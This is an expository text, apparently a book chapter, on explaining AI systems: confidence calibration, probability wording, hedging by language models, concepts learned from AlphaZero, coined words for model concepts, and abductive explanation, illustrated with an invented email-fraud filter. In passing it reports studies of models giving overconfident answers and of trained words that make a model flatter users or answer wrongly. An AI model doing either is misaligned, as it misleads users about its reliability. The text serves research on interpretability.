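An explanation can include the right concepts but leave out how sure the system is. In the experiment with fraudulent emails, for example, people saw whether the model had detected each concept but not how strongly. Confidence is probably the internal measure users encounter most often, whether as a percentage, a word such as "likely" or only in the tone of an answer.

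To express a system's uncertainty well, developers have to obtain a number, calibrate it so that it matches how often the system is right, and choose words that readers will take to mean roughly that number. These steps can fail separately, so either a bad number or a poorly chosen word can mislead the user.

### Five ways to get a number

Suppose the email filter, a language model that answers "flag" or "pass", flags a message offering a tax refund. Its developers could measure its confidence in several ways, and the results might look like this.

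| Source | What the developers do | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Compare the possible answers. "Flag" has a probability of 0.43 and "pass" 0.07, so confidence is 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.07) | 86% |
| Self-check | Ask the model whether its answer is true, then compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" | 80% |
| Agreement | Run the model ten times and count how often it gives the same answer | 90% |
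| Probe | Train a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones by their activations | 75% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | 98% |

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes stated confidence as the easiest measure to obtain in deployed systems. It needs no access to the model's internals but is hard to interpret. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested stated confidence in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

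In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that stated confidence is not mainly an estimate of being right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated percentage only 51–68% of the time, where 50% is chance, and the higher token probability 62–80% of the time. Stated percentages were better at distinguishing answers the model gave from answers it withheld, by a median of 20 percentage points, while token probabilities were better by only 2.

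A model that withheld every answer with a low stated confidence could also produce such a gap. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice to answer or withhold, but it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. "I'm 98% sure" may therefore mean mainly that the model will stand by its answer.

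Results from newer models are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90% or more on 123 answers. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is more encouraging. It scored 15 models on 200 questions by the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, and two models beat the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident.

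The prompt also affects how well a model's stated confidence is calibrated. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested prompts that define the numbers, for example 95–100 as "absolutely certain". These prompts improved calibration in every model, but older models, unlike the newest ones, lost some accuracy.

### Checking the number against the outcomes

Suppose the filter scores 400 emails, 100 of them near 0.86 and 300 near 0.10. Of the first group, 70 prove fraudulent, and of the second, 30. The low scores are calibrated, since 10% of those emails are fraudulent. The high scores are 16 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

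ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of emails in group *m*, *N* is the total and accuracyₘ is, in this example, the share that are fraudulent. Here

ECE = (100/400) × |0.86 − 0.70| + (300/400) × |0.10 − 0.10| = 0.04.

An average error of 4 points looks harmless, but the recipient sees warnings only on the flagged emails, where the error is 16 points.

Developers can fix this by showing 0.70 whenever the filter computes 0.86. With more groups of scores, they can fit a curve through them. A common shortcut, temperature scaling, divides the scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant of 2.1 turns 0.86 into 0.70, but it also turns 0.10 into 0.26 and makes scores that were already accurate wrong. All these methods require emails whose true status is known, and the corrections work only while new emails resemble those.

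To be useful, confidence scores must be calibrated and must also discriminate, which here means ranking fraudulent emails above legitimate ones. A quarter of the 400 emails are fraudulent, so a filter that gave every email a score of 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to open. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a random fraudulent email scores higher than a random legitimate one. The filter's AUC is 0.80 if ties count as half, and neither repair changes it because neither changes the ranking.

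Even a model with well-calibrated confidence may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of such a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

### How people read probability words

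The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed scale for expressing probability in words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" as 90–100% and "virtually certain" as 99–100%, with slightly fuzzy boundaries. On this scale, the flagged emails, at 70%, are "likely" to be fraudulent, and "almost certain" would be far too strong.

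One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, reports that each person is fairly consistent in how they interpret such words but that people differ widely from each other. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may also interpret a term differently when the consequences seem serious, and that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

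Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's scale of probability terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group saw only the words and could consult a table converting them to numbers, while the other saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers in the sentence raised the share of people who understood the terms as intended from 27% to 40%, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net.

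Most people still interpret the words outside the intended range, even with the numbers in front of them. The ranges may be part of the problem. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an alternative scale that colleagues built from what Americans said the words meant in daily use. It matched the interpretations of British and Australian readers about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official scale. For most people, "very likely" starts well below 90%. Budescu gives 60–85% as an example range for "likely". On such a scale, calibration would change the filter's wording from "very likely" at 86% to "likely" at 70%.

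A system should put the number next to the word, as in "likely (about 70%)", to serve both readers who prefer words and readers who prefer numbers. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment. Words with numerical ranges, and ranges alone, both produced better agreement with the official scale than words alone. But people prefer words, and Budescu notes that exact figures can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Putting the numbers in a separate table helps little. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Union's food safety authority, reports that access to the conversion table reduced misunderstanding only slightly.

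Writers, as well as readers, differ in what they take words to mean. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) studied how forecasters turn data into text and found that they attached different meanings to the same words. A misunderstood time phrase could lead a crew to unload a supply boat in the wrong weather. Reiter's later account, published by the software company Arria, recommends words that most people interpret in the same way, such as "by midnight", which nearly everyone took to mean 00:00. Readers often preferred the resulting computer-written forecasts to human ones, partly because the wording was more consistent.

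A system should choose probability words that readers interpret consistently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a hedge as a spread of probabilities that readers might perceive, instead of one number. If two words both average 70%, the one with the narrower spread is the better choice. "Possible" is a poor choice by this standard. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions and found that the numbers for "possible" varied most, as studies of people had suggested they would. The models' numbers were close to people's, though somewhat higher.

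### What models know and what users think they know

Few chatbots display a calibrated measure of their confidence, so users infer it from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They collected answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities. The 301 participants each read 40 of the questions with a model's answer and, in most conditions, its explanation. They estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence.

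| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

After reading the models' ordinary explanations, the people in this table were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' useful information about their own reliability therefore didn't reach the reader.

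In a second experiment, the explanations stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and also varied in length. People responded strongly to the wording, which shows that they can use such cues. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them recognise wrong answers. A long explanation may therefore offset a statement that the model is unsure.

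Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" with a low value. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation based on selected answers, and the researchers tuned the cut-off points, but they report that the exact settings made little difference.

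People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better source. Someone who receives a doubtful email usually has one, because they can phone the sender.

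A general warning on every answer may appropriately lower users' trust, but it can't show them which answers to trust less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people saw messages about the risks of using language models for health information and 116 did not. The messages lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale.

### Should the model choose its own hedges?

The simplest way to match wording to confidence would be to let the model choose between words like "perhaps" and "certainly". Its usage might be informative even if it differs from ours. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was 80% confident, readers could use a table to translate the word.

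Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built tables that convert phrases such as "possible" into probabilities. They first collected the values people give to 115 phrases, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". These values predicted errors in GPT-4o's answers better than two standard measures on one set of science questions, but did worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems. They then learned separate values for each model from how often its answers were right. If "possible" were the only hedge in 100 answers and 80 of them were right, the best value for "possible" would be 0.80. Their method also pulls the values of similar phrases together, since some phrases are too rare to measure alone. It performed about as well as methods that need several answers to each question.

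A table like this works only if the model uses hedges consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 collections of questions. It measured internal confidence by agreement among repeated answers, then averaged it over all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge. The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted from one task to another. For Qwen3-32B, the order of the hedges had a correlation between tasks of 0.88 when sentences without a hedge were included, but only 0.27 when they were excluded, so the model mostly distinguished hedging from not hedging.

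A model can also hedge out of stylistic habit. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the model's internal confidence, estimated partly from its hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. A user who took its "wait, let me check" as a sign of doubt would have been mistaken.

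However, whether a model's words match its internal confidence depends on how researchers measure that confidence. Across the models that Gani and colleagues tested, the decisiveness of whole answers correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with agreement among samples. A model may not have a single internal confidence for its words to match.

Wording that perfectly matches a model's internal confidence can still mislead the user. If the model is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time, "almost certainly" accurately describes its confidence but overstates how likely the answer is to be correct. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that calibration to a model's confidence and calibration to its accuracy diverge in practice. An auditor may want hedges that reveal the model's internal state, whereas a person warned about an email needs to know how often such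 warnings are right.

Training can improve how a system words its uncertainty. *Not One Belief* cites early work in which researchers taught GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a more recent method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that improved the calibration of hedges. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) combines training with human ratings of hedges. The researchers sorted the hedges by average rating into bins 0.05 wide. For each answer, a rewriting model received up to 20 hedges from the bin that matched the measured confidence. Prompting takes fewer resources than training but is less dependable. The prompts that *MetaFaith* recommends made almost no difference to the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested.

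None of this is necessary for the email filter. It reports one number, so its developers can calibrate that number and use a fixed rule to choose the word for it. The task is harder for a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs, because each claim may need its own hedge.

### Unsure about what?

A single confidence value doesn't show why a system is uncertain. Suppose a fraud filter gives two emails a score of 0.5 each. The first has strong signs of fraud and equally strong signs of a genuine sender. The second is in a language that hardly appeared in the training data. The recipient of the first could find out whether it is genuine by checking the sender's address, while the recipient of the second should ignore the score.

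The IPCC addresses this with a second scale, separate from likelihood, for confidence in a finding. Confidence ranges from "very low" to "very high", depending on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Under their rules, the first email might be called "about as likely as not" to be fraudulent, but the second would get no probability, only a statement such as "limited evidence".

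Another option is to show uncertainty for each part of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other groups saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

Showing uncertainty in more detail did not make people more careful. Showing it for each word made them agree with the model more often. Showing it for each step, or as a single score for the whole answer, made them less confident in their own answers. The display for each step also made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays also differed in how the numbers were produced and how they looked (a bar, a diagram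 and coloured words), so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences in the results.

Another weakness of word-level uncertainty is that it may reflect a choice between synonyms, such as "start" and "begin", rather than doubt about the facts. Step-level uncertainty is closer to what readers need, but people seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that people reading long answers still have to decide which uncertainties matter for their task and what to do about them, and studies how a system could help.

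The filter could follow the same principle in two sentences: "This message is likely to be fraudulent (about 70%). The filter could not verify whether the address belongs to your colleague." The second sentence shows the recipient what to check. The developers would have to test whether people then check it or take the sentence as a sign that the filter's own checks were sufficient.

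## What if people have no word for what a model uses?

People can understand "The filter could not verify the address" because they already have words for everything in it. But there is no word for the odd mixture of brackets and greetings, one of the made-up candidates for explaining the email filter's flags. A system limited to existing vocabulary would probably describe it with the nearest term, such as "informal".

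Suppose the feature for this mixture is active in 20 of 100 messages. Forty of the 100 are informal, including 16 of those 20. The explanation "Flagged for its informal tone" reads well and is partly true, but it loses the distinction that the filter draws. Someone who used it to predict the feature would be wrong about 28 messages: 24 informal ones in which the feature is inactive and 4 formal ones in which it is active. Someone who always guessed "inactive" would be wrong about only 20.

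Neural networks may also use patterns that people have no word for in photographs of the retina. They can tell a patient's sex from these photographs, although ophthalmologists can't do so above chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula that predicts sex from measurements doctors already have names for, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. Its AUC was 0.78 in young adults, while deep networks reached 0.93 and 0.97 on other collections. Different patients and larger training sets may explain part of the gap, but the networks may also use patterns that the named measurements leave out.

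A good word may be missing for different reasons. Sometimes the model uses a concept that people could learn. For example, a fraud filter might respond to messages that pretend to continue a conversation that never took place, which most people would recognise after a few examples. Sometimes the pattern is too complicated to state briefly, such as a weighted sum of forty punctuation counts. Sometimes the model uses a cue that is irrelevant to what it is judging. If the fraudulent messages in the training data happened to end with a blank line, the filter might respond to blank lines, which people can name but have no reason to care about. Even if most neurons respond mainly to one thing, that thing could be any of these three kinds.

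### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people could learn, because programs play it better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. But those concepts may not explain why such programs play so well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

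Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions in which two versions of the program, of slightly different strength, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with inferior ones it had considered. They then searched for a vector **v**, with few non-zero entries, that satisfied

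**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where **z**⁺ₜ is the activation in the chosen continuation and **z**⁻ₜ the one in the inferior continuation. Suppose the first two activations are (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the chosen line, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) in the inferior one. Then **v** = (1, 0) fits, because 2 is more than 1 and 3 is more than 1. The result resembles a concept activation vector, except that nobody has to supply labelled examples.

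Most such vectors are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's choice, trained an earlier version of the program on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Before training, the earlier version agreed with the final version's move less than 20% of the time. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and separately from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The novelty test relies on human games, which may not contain every idea people have had.

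Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four, and no two players shared a concept. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
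|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move. Together the players went from 25% to 47%.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn move, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Players would understand the label "tactical", but it would not help them find the move. Schut and colleagues describe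 the concept in terms of tactics, weaknesses and piece placement, but warn that their description may not capture its depth.

The evidence is promising but thin. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 seems too small, because that mixture of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The players may also have learned a more general habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level already do this. A better answer would be to test players on new puzzles for a concept they had not studied. If scores rose on those too, the players would have learned to expect AlphaZero's style rather than a particular concept.

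### Coining a word

The grandmasters could learn without words because a chess position and its continuation show the idea directly. Other fields may need new vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that models need to learn. They argue that a good word, such as "doomscroll", is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It can also be combined with other words. Researchers who call a neuron's concept "sentiment" will tend to assume it matches the human idea, but they are more likely to remember to check if they call it "sentiment_M", with M for machine.

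One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe anything, though sometimes only at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but ask what conversation would be like without the word "house". Their reply is convincing for concepts people discuss often. A developer who sees the same feature every day would benefit from a word for it, but someone who receives one flagged email a month would be better off with the long description.

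To teach a language model a new word, researchers add one entry to its vocabulary, with its own embedding, and freeze everything else. They then collect prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For the word "~short", a prompt might be a question followed by "Give me a ~short answer", with a brief answer preferred to a long one. Training changes only the new embedding. In later experiments, the main part of the loss was

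−log σ(β(*r* − *r*₀)),

where *r* is the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, *r*₀ is the value of *r* before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Suppose the preferred answer starts out a quarter as likely as the rejected one, and training makes them equally likely. Then *r* − *r*₀ is log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.2 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. A second term keeps the preferred answer itself likely. The model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word.

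Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used this method to learn a word for the kind of answer that Gemma, an open model from Google, scores highly. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In one example, the first request produced an effusive recipe for tiramisu and the second produced a refusal to give the recipe. The word can therefore reveal something about how Gemma scores answers, but the ordinary word "good" might have done the same, and the experiment needs that comparison.

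### Checking what the word means

In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven properties of answers and then asked the model what the words meant. A model can make up a definition, so they checked each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. If the definition is right, it should change the model's answers in the same way the word does. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

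| Property | Trained word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Very long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions often worked well, with help from a stronger model that summarised the answers to a dozen questions about each word. The failure with "like" shows why the check is necessary. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that researchers don't yet know when a model can describe what it has learned.

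A definition can also reproduce the behaviour, and so pass this check, but be useless to people because they wouldn't understand it. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer", which cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different Google model. The researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms.

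Some synonyms probably reflect where a word's training started. The researchers trained one word to mean frequent use of "like", starting from the embedding of "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as its synonyms. None of these had much effect on the model's answers. A developer could detect this problem by training the same word from several starting points and keeping only the meanings that recur.

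Most of the properties in these experiments already have names, so a new word isn't strictly necessary. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared two trained words with ordinary instructions in another model. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instructions did better, closing 85.7% against the word's 69.2%. When a prompt contained both words, the figure for child-friendly answers dropped to 23.4%. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains its words on collections of definitions instead of sample answers. Both methods require somebody to know the concept beforehand.

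In a test of a less familiar concept, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for a small model. The word stood for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer, a property people can't easily see. The small model produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This shows that one model can learn a concept defined by another. But nobody tested whether people could learn it too, which matters most to users. This could be tested directly by showing people some answers that fit the word and some that don't, then asking them to sort new ones.

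### Cues that nobody should learn

Before anyone learns a new concept from a model, somebody has to check that it is worth learning. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, investigated which descriptions vision-language models match most closely with pictures of birds, flowers, pets, dogs, cars and aircraft. They had a language model write descriptions of each class and rewarded it for

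average similarity to the pictures − penalty for drifting from its usual language.

The vision-language model computed the similarity, so the descriptions gradually changed to suit that model. The 42 experiments paired each of seven models with each of six collections of pictures. In 33 of them, the new descriptions identified the pictures better than 80 generic phrases did.

Many of the successful descriptions, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name of the class, added no knowledge about the thing in the picture. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call such descriptions spurious. In 26 of the 33 experiments, spurious descriptions accounted for nearly all or a considerable part of the improvement. For one model, SigLIP, training began with descriptions of a Chihuahua's size and ears and ended with stories about a pet called Huey who had died.

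Even the informative descriptions often mentioned things a picture doesn't show, such as a bird being North American. Such non-visual information was a major factor in 15 of the 19 experiments where informative descriptions clearly helped on their own. That detail is at least true of the bird, and it may help the model because habitats and captions tend to go together.

These results show which texts a model places close to pictures, but they don't prove that it recognises a dog by the words "click to enlarge". In a direct test, adding "Click to enlarge." to a plain caption raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2% to 78.2% and slightly lowered CLIP's. The effect is small but worth investigating. ChatGPT also did most of the sorting into informative and spurious descriptions, and it agreed with the researchers' judgement 86% of the time.

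A coined word would be harmful here. If the email filter's developers named its response to blank lines "pattern 37", users might mistake an accident of the training data for an insight into fraud. AlphaZero's results in chess are some evidence that its ideas are good, but the filter's developers would have to check whether blank lines still predict fraud in messages from other sources. If they don't, the developers should describe the filter's response in plain words and remove it.

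### Who has to learn the new words?

Even useful words take effort to learn. A comment on *sapir whorf for rationalists*, a forum post about new terminology, points out that a new word burdens the community as well as the person who introduces it. It may also benefit only experts. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because the concepts had to be just within their players' reach. Each puzzle took considerable time, whereas the recipient of a suspicious email has perhaps half a minute.

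People can learn a concept from examples without a definition or even a name, as the grandmasters did. There is some evidence that examples help other people too. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, example pictures worked nearly as well as lists of concepts. But those pictures were of familiar scenes, so the experiment doesn't show whether laypeople can learn an unfamiliar concept this way.

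In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model could tutor people, adapting its examples to what each person already knows. They warn that this depends on the model cooperating and may miss important behaviour, so they recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work. They also expect the tutoring to be hard to evaluate because every conversation will be different.

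For messages written to look like replies in an existing conversation, the filter could show the recipient two earlier messages of the same kind and one genuine reply that it let through. Without the genuine reply, the recipient might think the filter flags every subject line beginning with "Re:". If people still can't sort new messages after seeing many such examples, the pattern may be too complicated to teach, and naming it would only make it sound understood. The filter could then show how much the unnamed pattern added to the score, with a note that nobody has a good description of it. That gives the recipient little basis for disputing the score, so a lender who had to justify refusing a loan would need a model that didn't depend on such a pattern.

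## How does abductive reasoning structure an explanation?

Suppose the email filter flags an invoice from a supplier whose invoices it has let through for years. Even if its developers have a good word for every concept it uses, someone still has to work out which of them accounts for this flag. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning, from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, abduction. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, give the form he presented in a Harvard lecture in 1903:

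1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be expected.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Here C is the flag, and A is the hypothesis that the supplier wrote from a new address that the filter did not recognise. An attachment request from an unknown sender is enough to trigger a flag, so A would make the flag unsurprising. The recipient therefore has reason to suspect that A is true.

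### How abduction differs from deduction and induction

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Peirce at first treated abduction as a rearranged syllogism. The same three statements about the filter can illustrate all three kinds of inference.

| Inference | Starting points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The filter flags all attachment requests from strangers. This message is one. | The filter flags this message. |
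| Induction | These messages were attachment requests from strangers. The filter flagged them. | The filter flags all attachment requests from strangers. |
| Abduction | The filter flags all attachment requests from strangers. It flagged this message. | This message is an attachment request from a stranger. |

The deduction's conclusion must be true if its premises are true, but the next message could prove the induction wrong. The abduction may already be wrong, because the filter also flags known senders who combine an attachment request with time pressure.

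Peirce later gave up the syllogisms and described abduction as the first stage of an inquiry. The inquirer uses abduction to propose a hypothesis, deduction to work out what else would be true if the hypothesis were correct, and induction to check those predictions against experience.

Many philosophers now use "abduction" for something stronger, inference to the best explanation. In 1965, Gilbert Harman defined this as concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other (quoted in Information Philosopher, *Inference to the Best Explanation*). In Peter Lipton's later version, the explanation that would give the deepest understanding if true is also the most likely to be true (quoted in Elliott, 2021, *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*). Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, finds no mention of a "best" explanation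 in Peirce's writings on abduction. But according to *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), Peirce described abduction inconsistently, both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one, and research on language models has inherited the confusion.

The difference affects what a system can tell its users. Peirce's schema is enough to support "The filter may not have recognised the address". The claim "The filter flagged this because it did not recognise the address" is supported only if someone has compared that explanation with others.

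### Why this invoice and not the last one?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its first major finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative that didn't happen the foil.

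The recipient is probably comparing the invoice with last month's, which passed. Both invoices asked the recipient to open an attachment, so that request can't explain why the filter treated them differently, even though it added 2 to the score and might top a list of importance scores. If only the sender's address changed, the address explains the difference. The same flag also has another true explanation if the recipient asks why the filter flagged this invoice but passed a newsletter from a stranger. The filter recognised neither sender, so the answer is the attachment request.

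Explanations are also selective. People rarely want every cause of an event, and various biases influence which one or two they pick. Explanations are social too, because a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. The recipient knows who the supplier is but may not know that the filter treats a new address as an unknown sender. Finally, Miller argues that causes satisfy people more than statistics do. "Most flagged invoices come from new addresses" would leave the recipient wondering why a new address matters.

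A system that follows Miller's advice should still establish which causes were at work before it selects among them.

### Three hypotheses about the invoice

The developers can use the filter's internal measures as evidence to establish the causes. Suppose the filter again adds a remainder *r* for patterns outside its three concepts. The invoice contains an attachment request and the phrase "payment due in 7 days". Here are three rival hypotheses and the values each one predicts.

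| Hypothesis | Known sender | Time pressure | Remainder *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter did not recognise a new address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| It registered the payment terms as time pressure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It responded to an unnamed pattern in the layout | 1 | 0 | more than 1 | more than 0 |

All three hypotheses predict a value of 1 for the attachment request, so that value would not help to choose between them. The filter's confidence helps only a little. A score of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence and a score of 1 to 73%. A confidence of 73% would therefore count against the first hypothesis but not the third, because a remainder of 2 also gives a score of 1. The value for "known sender" separates the first hypothesis from the other two, and the value for "time pressure" then separates the second from the third.

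An ordinary network has no named values, so the developers could train probes for both concepts, then edit the message to check what affects the flag. The second hypothesis predicts that deleting the payment terms will lower the score from 1 to −1 and remove the flag. The other two predict no change.

Suppose the first hypothesis is the best explanation. The recipient now has a new surprising fact to explain: a regular supplier has written from an unfamiliar address. The supplier may have changed its billing service, or someone may be impersonating it. The recipient can't use the filter's values to tell which is true, but can call the telephone number on an old invoice to find out.

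### Should the user or the system do the reasoning?

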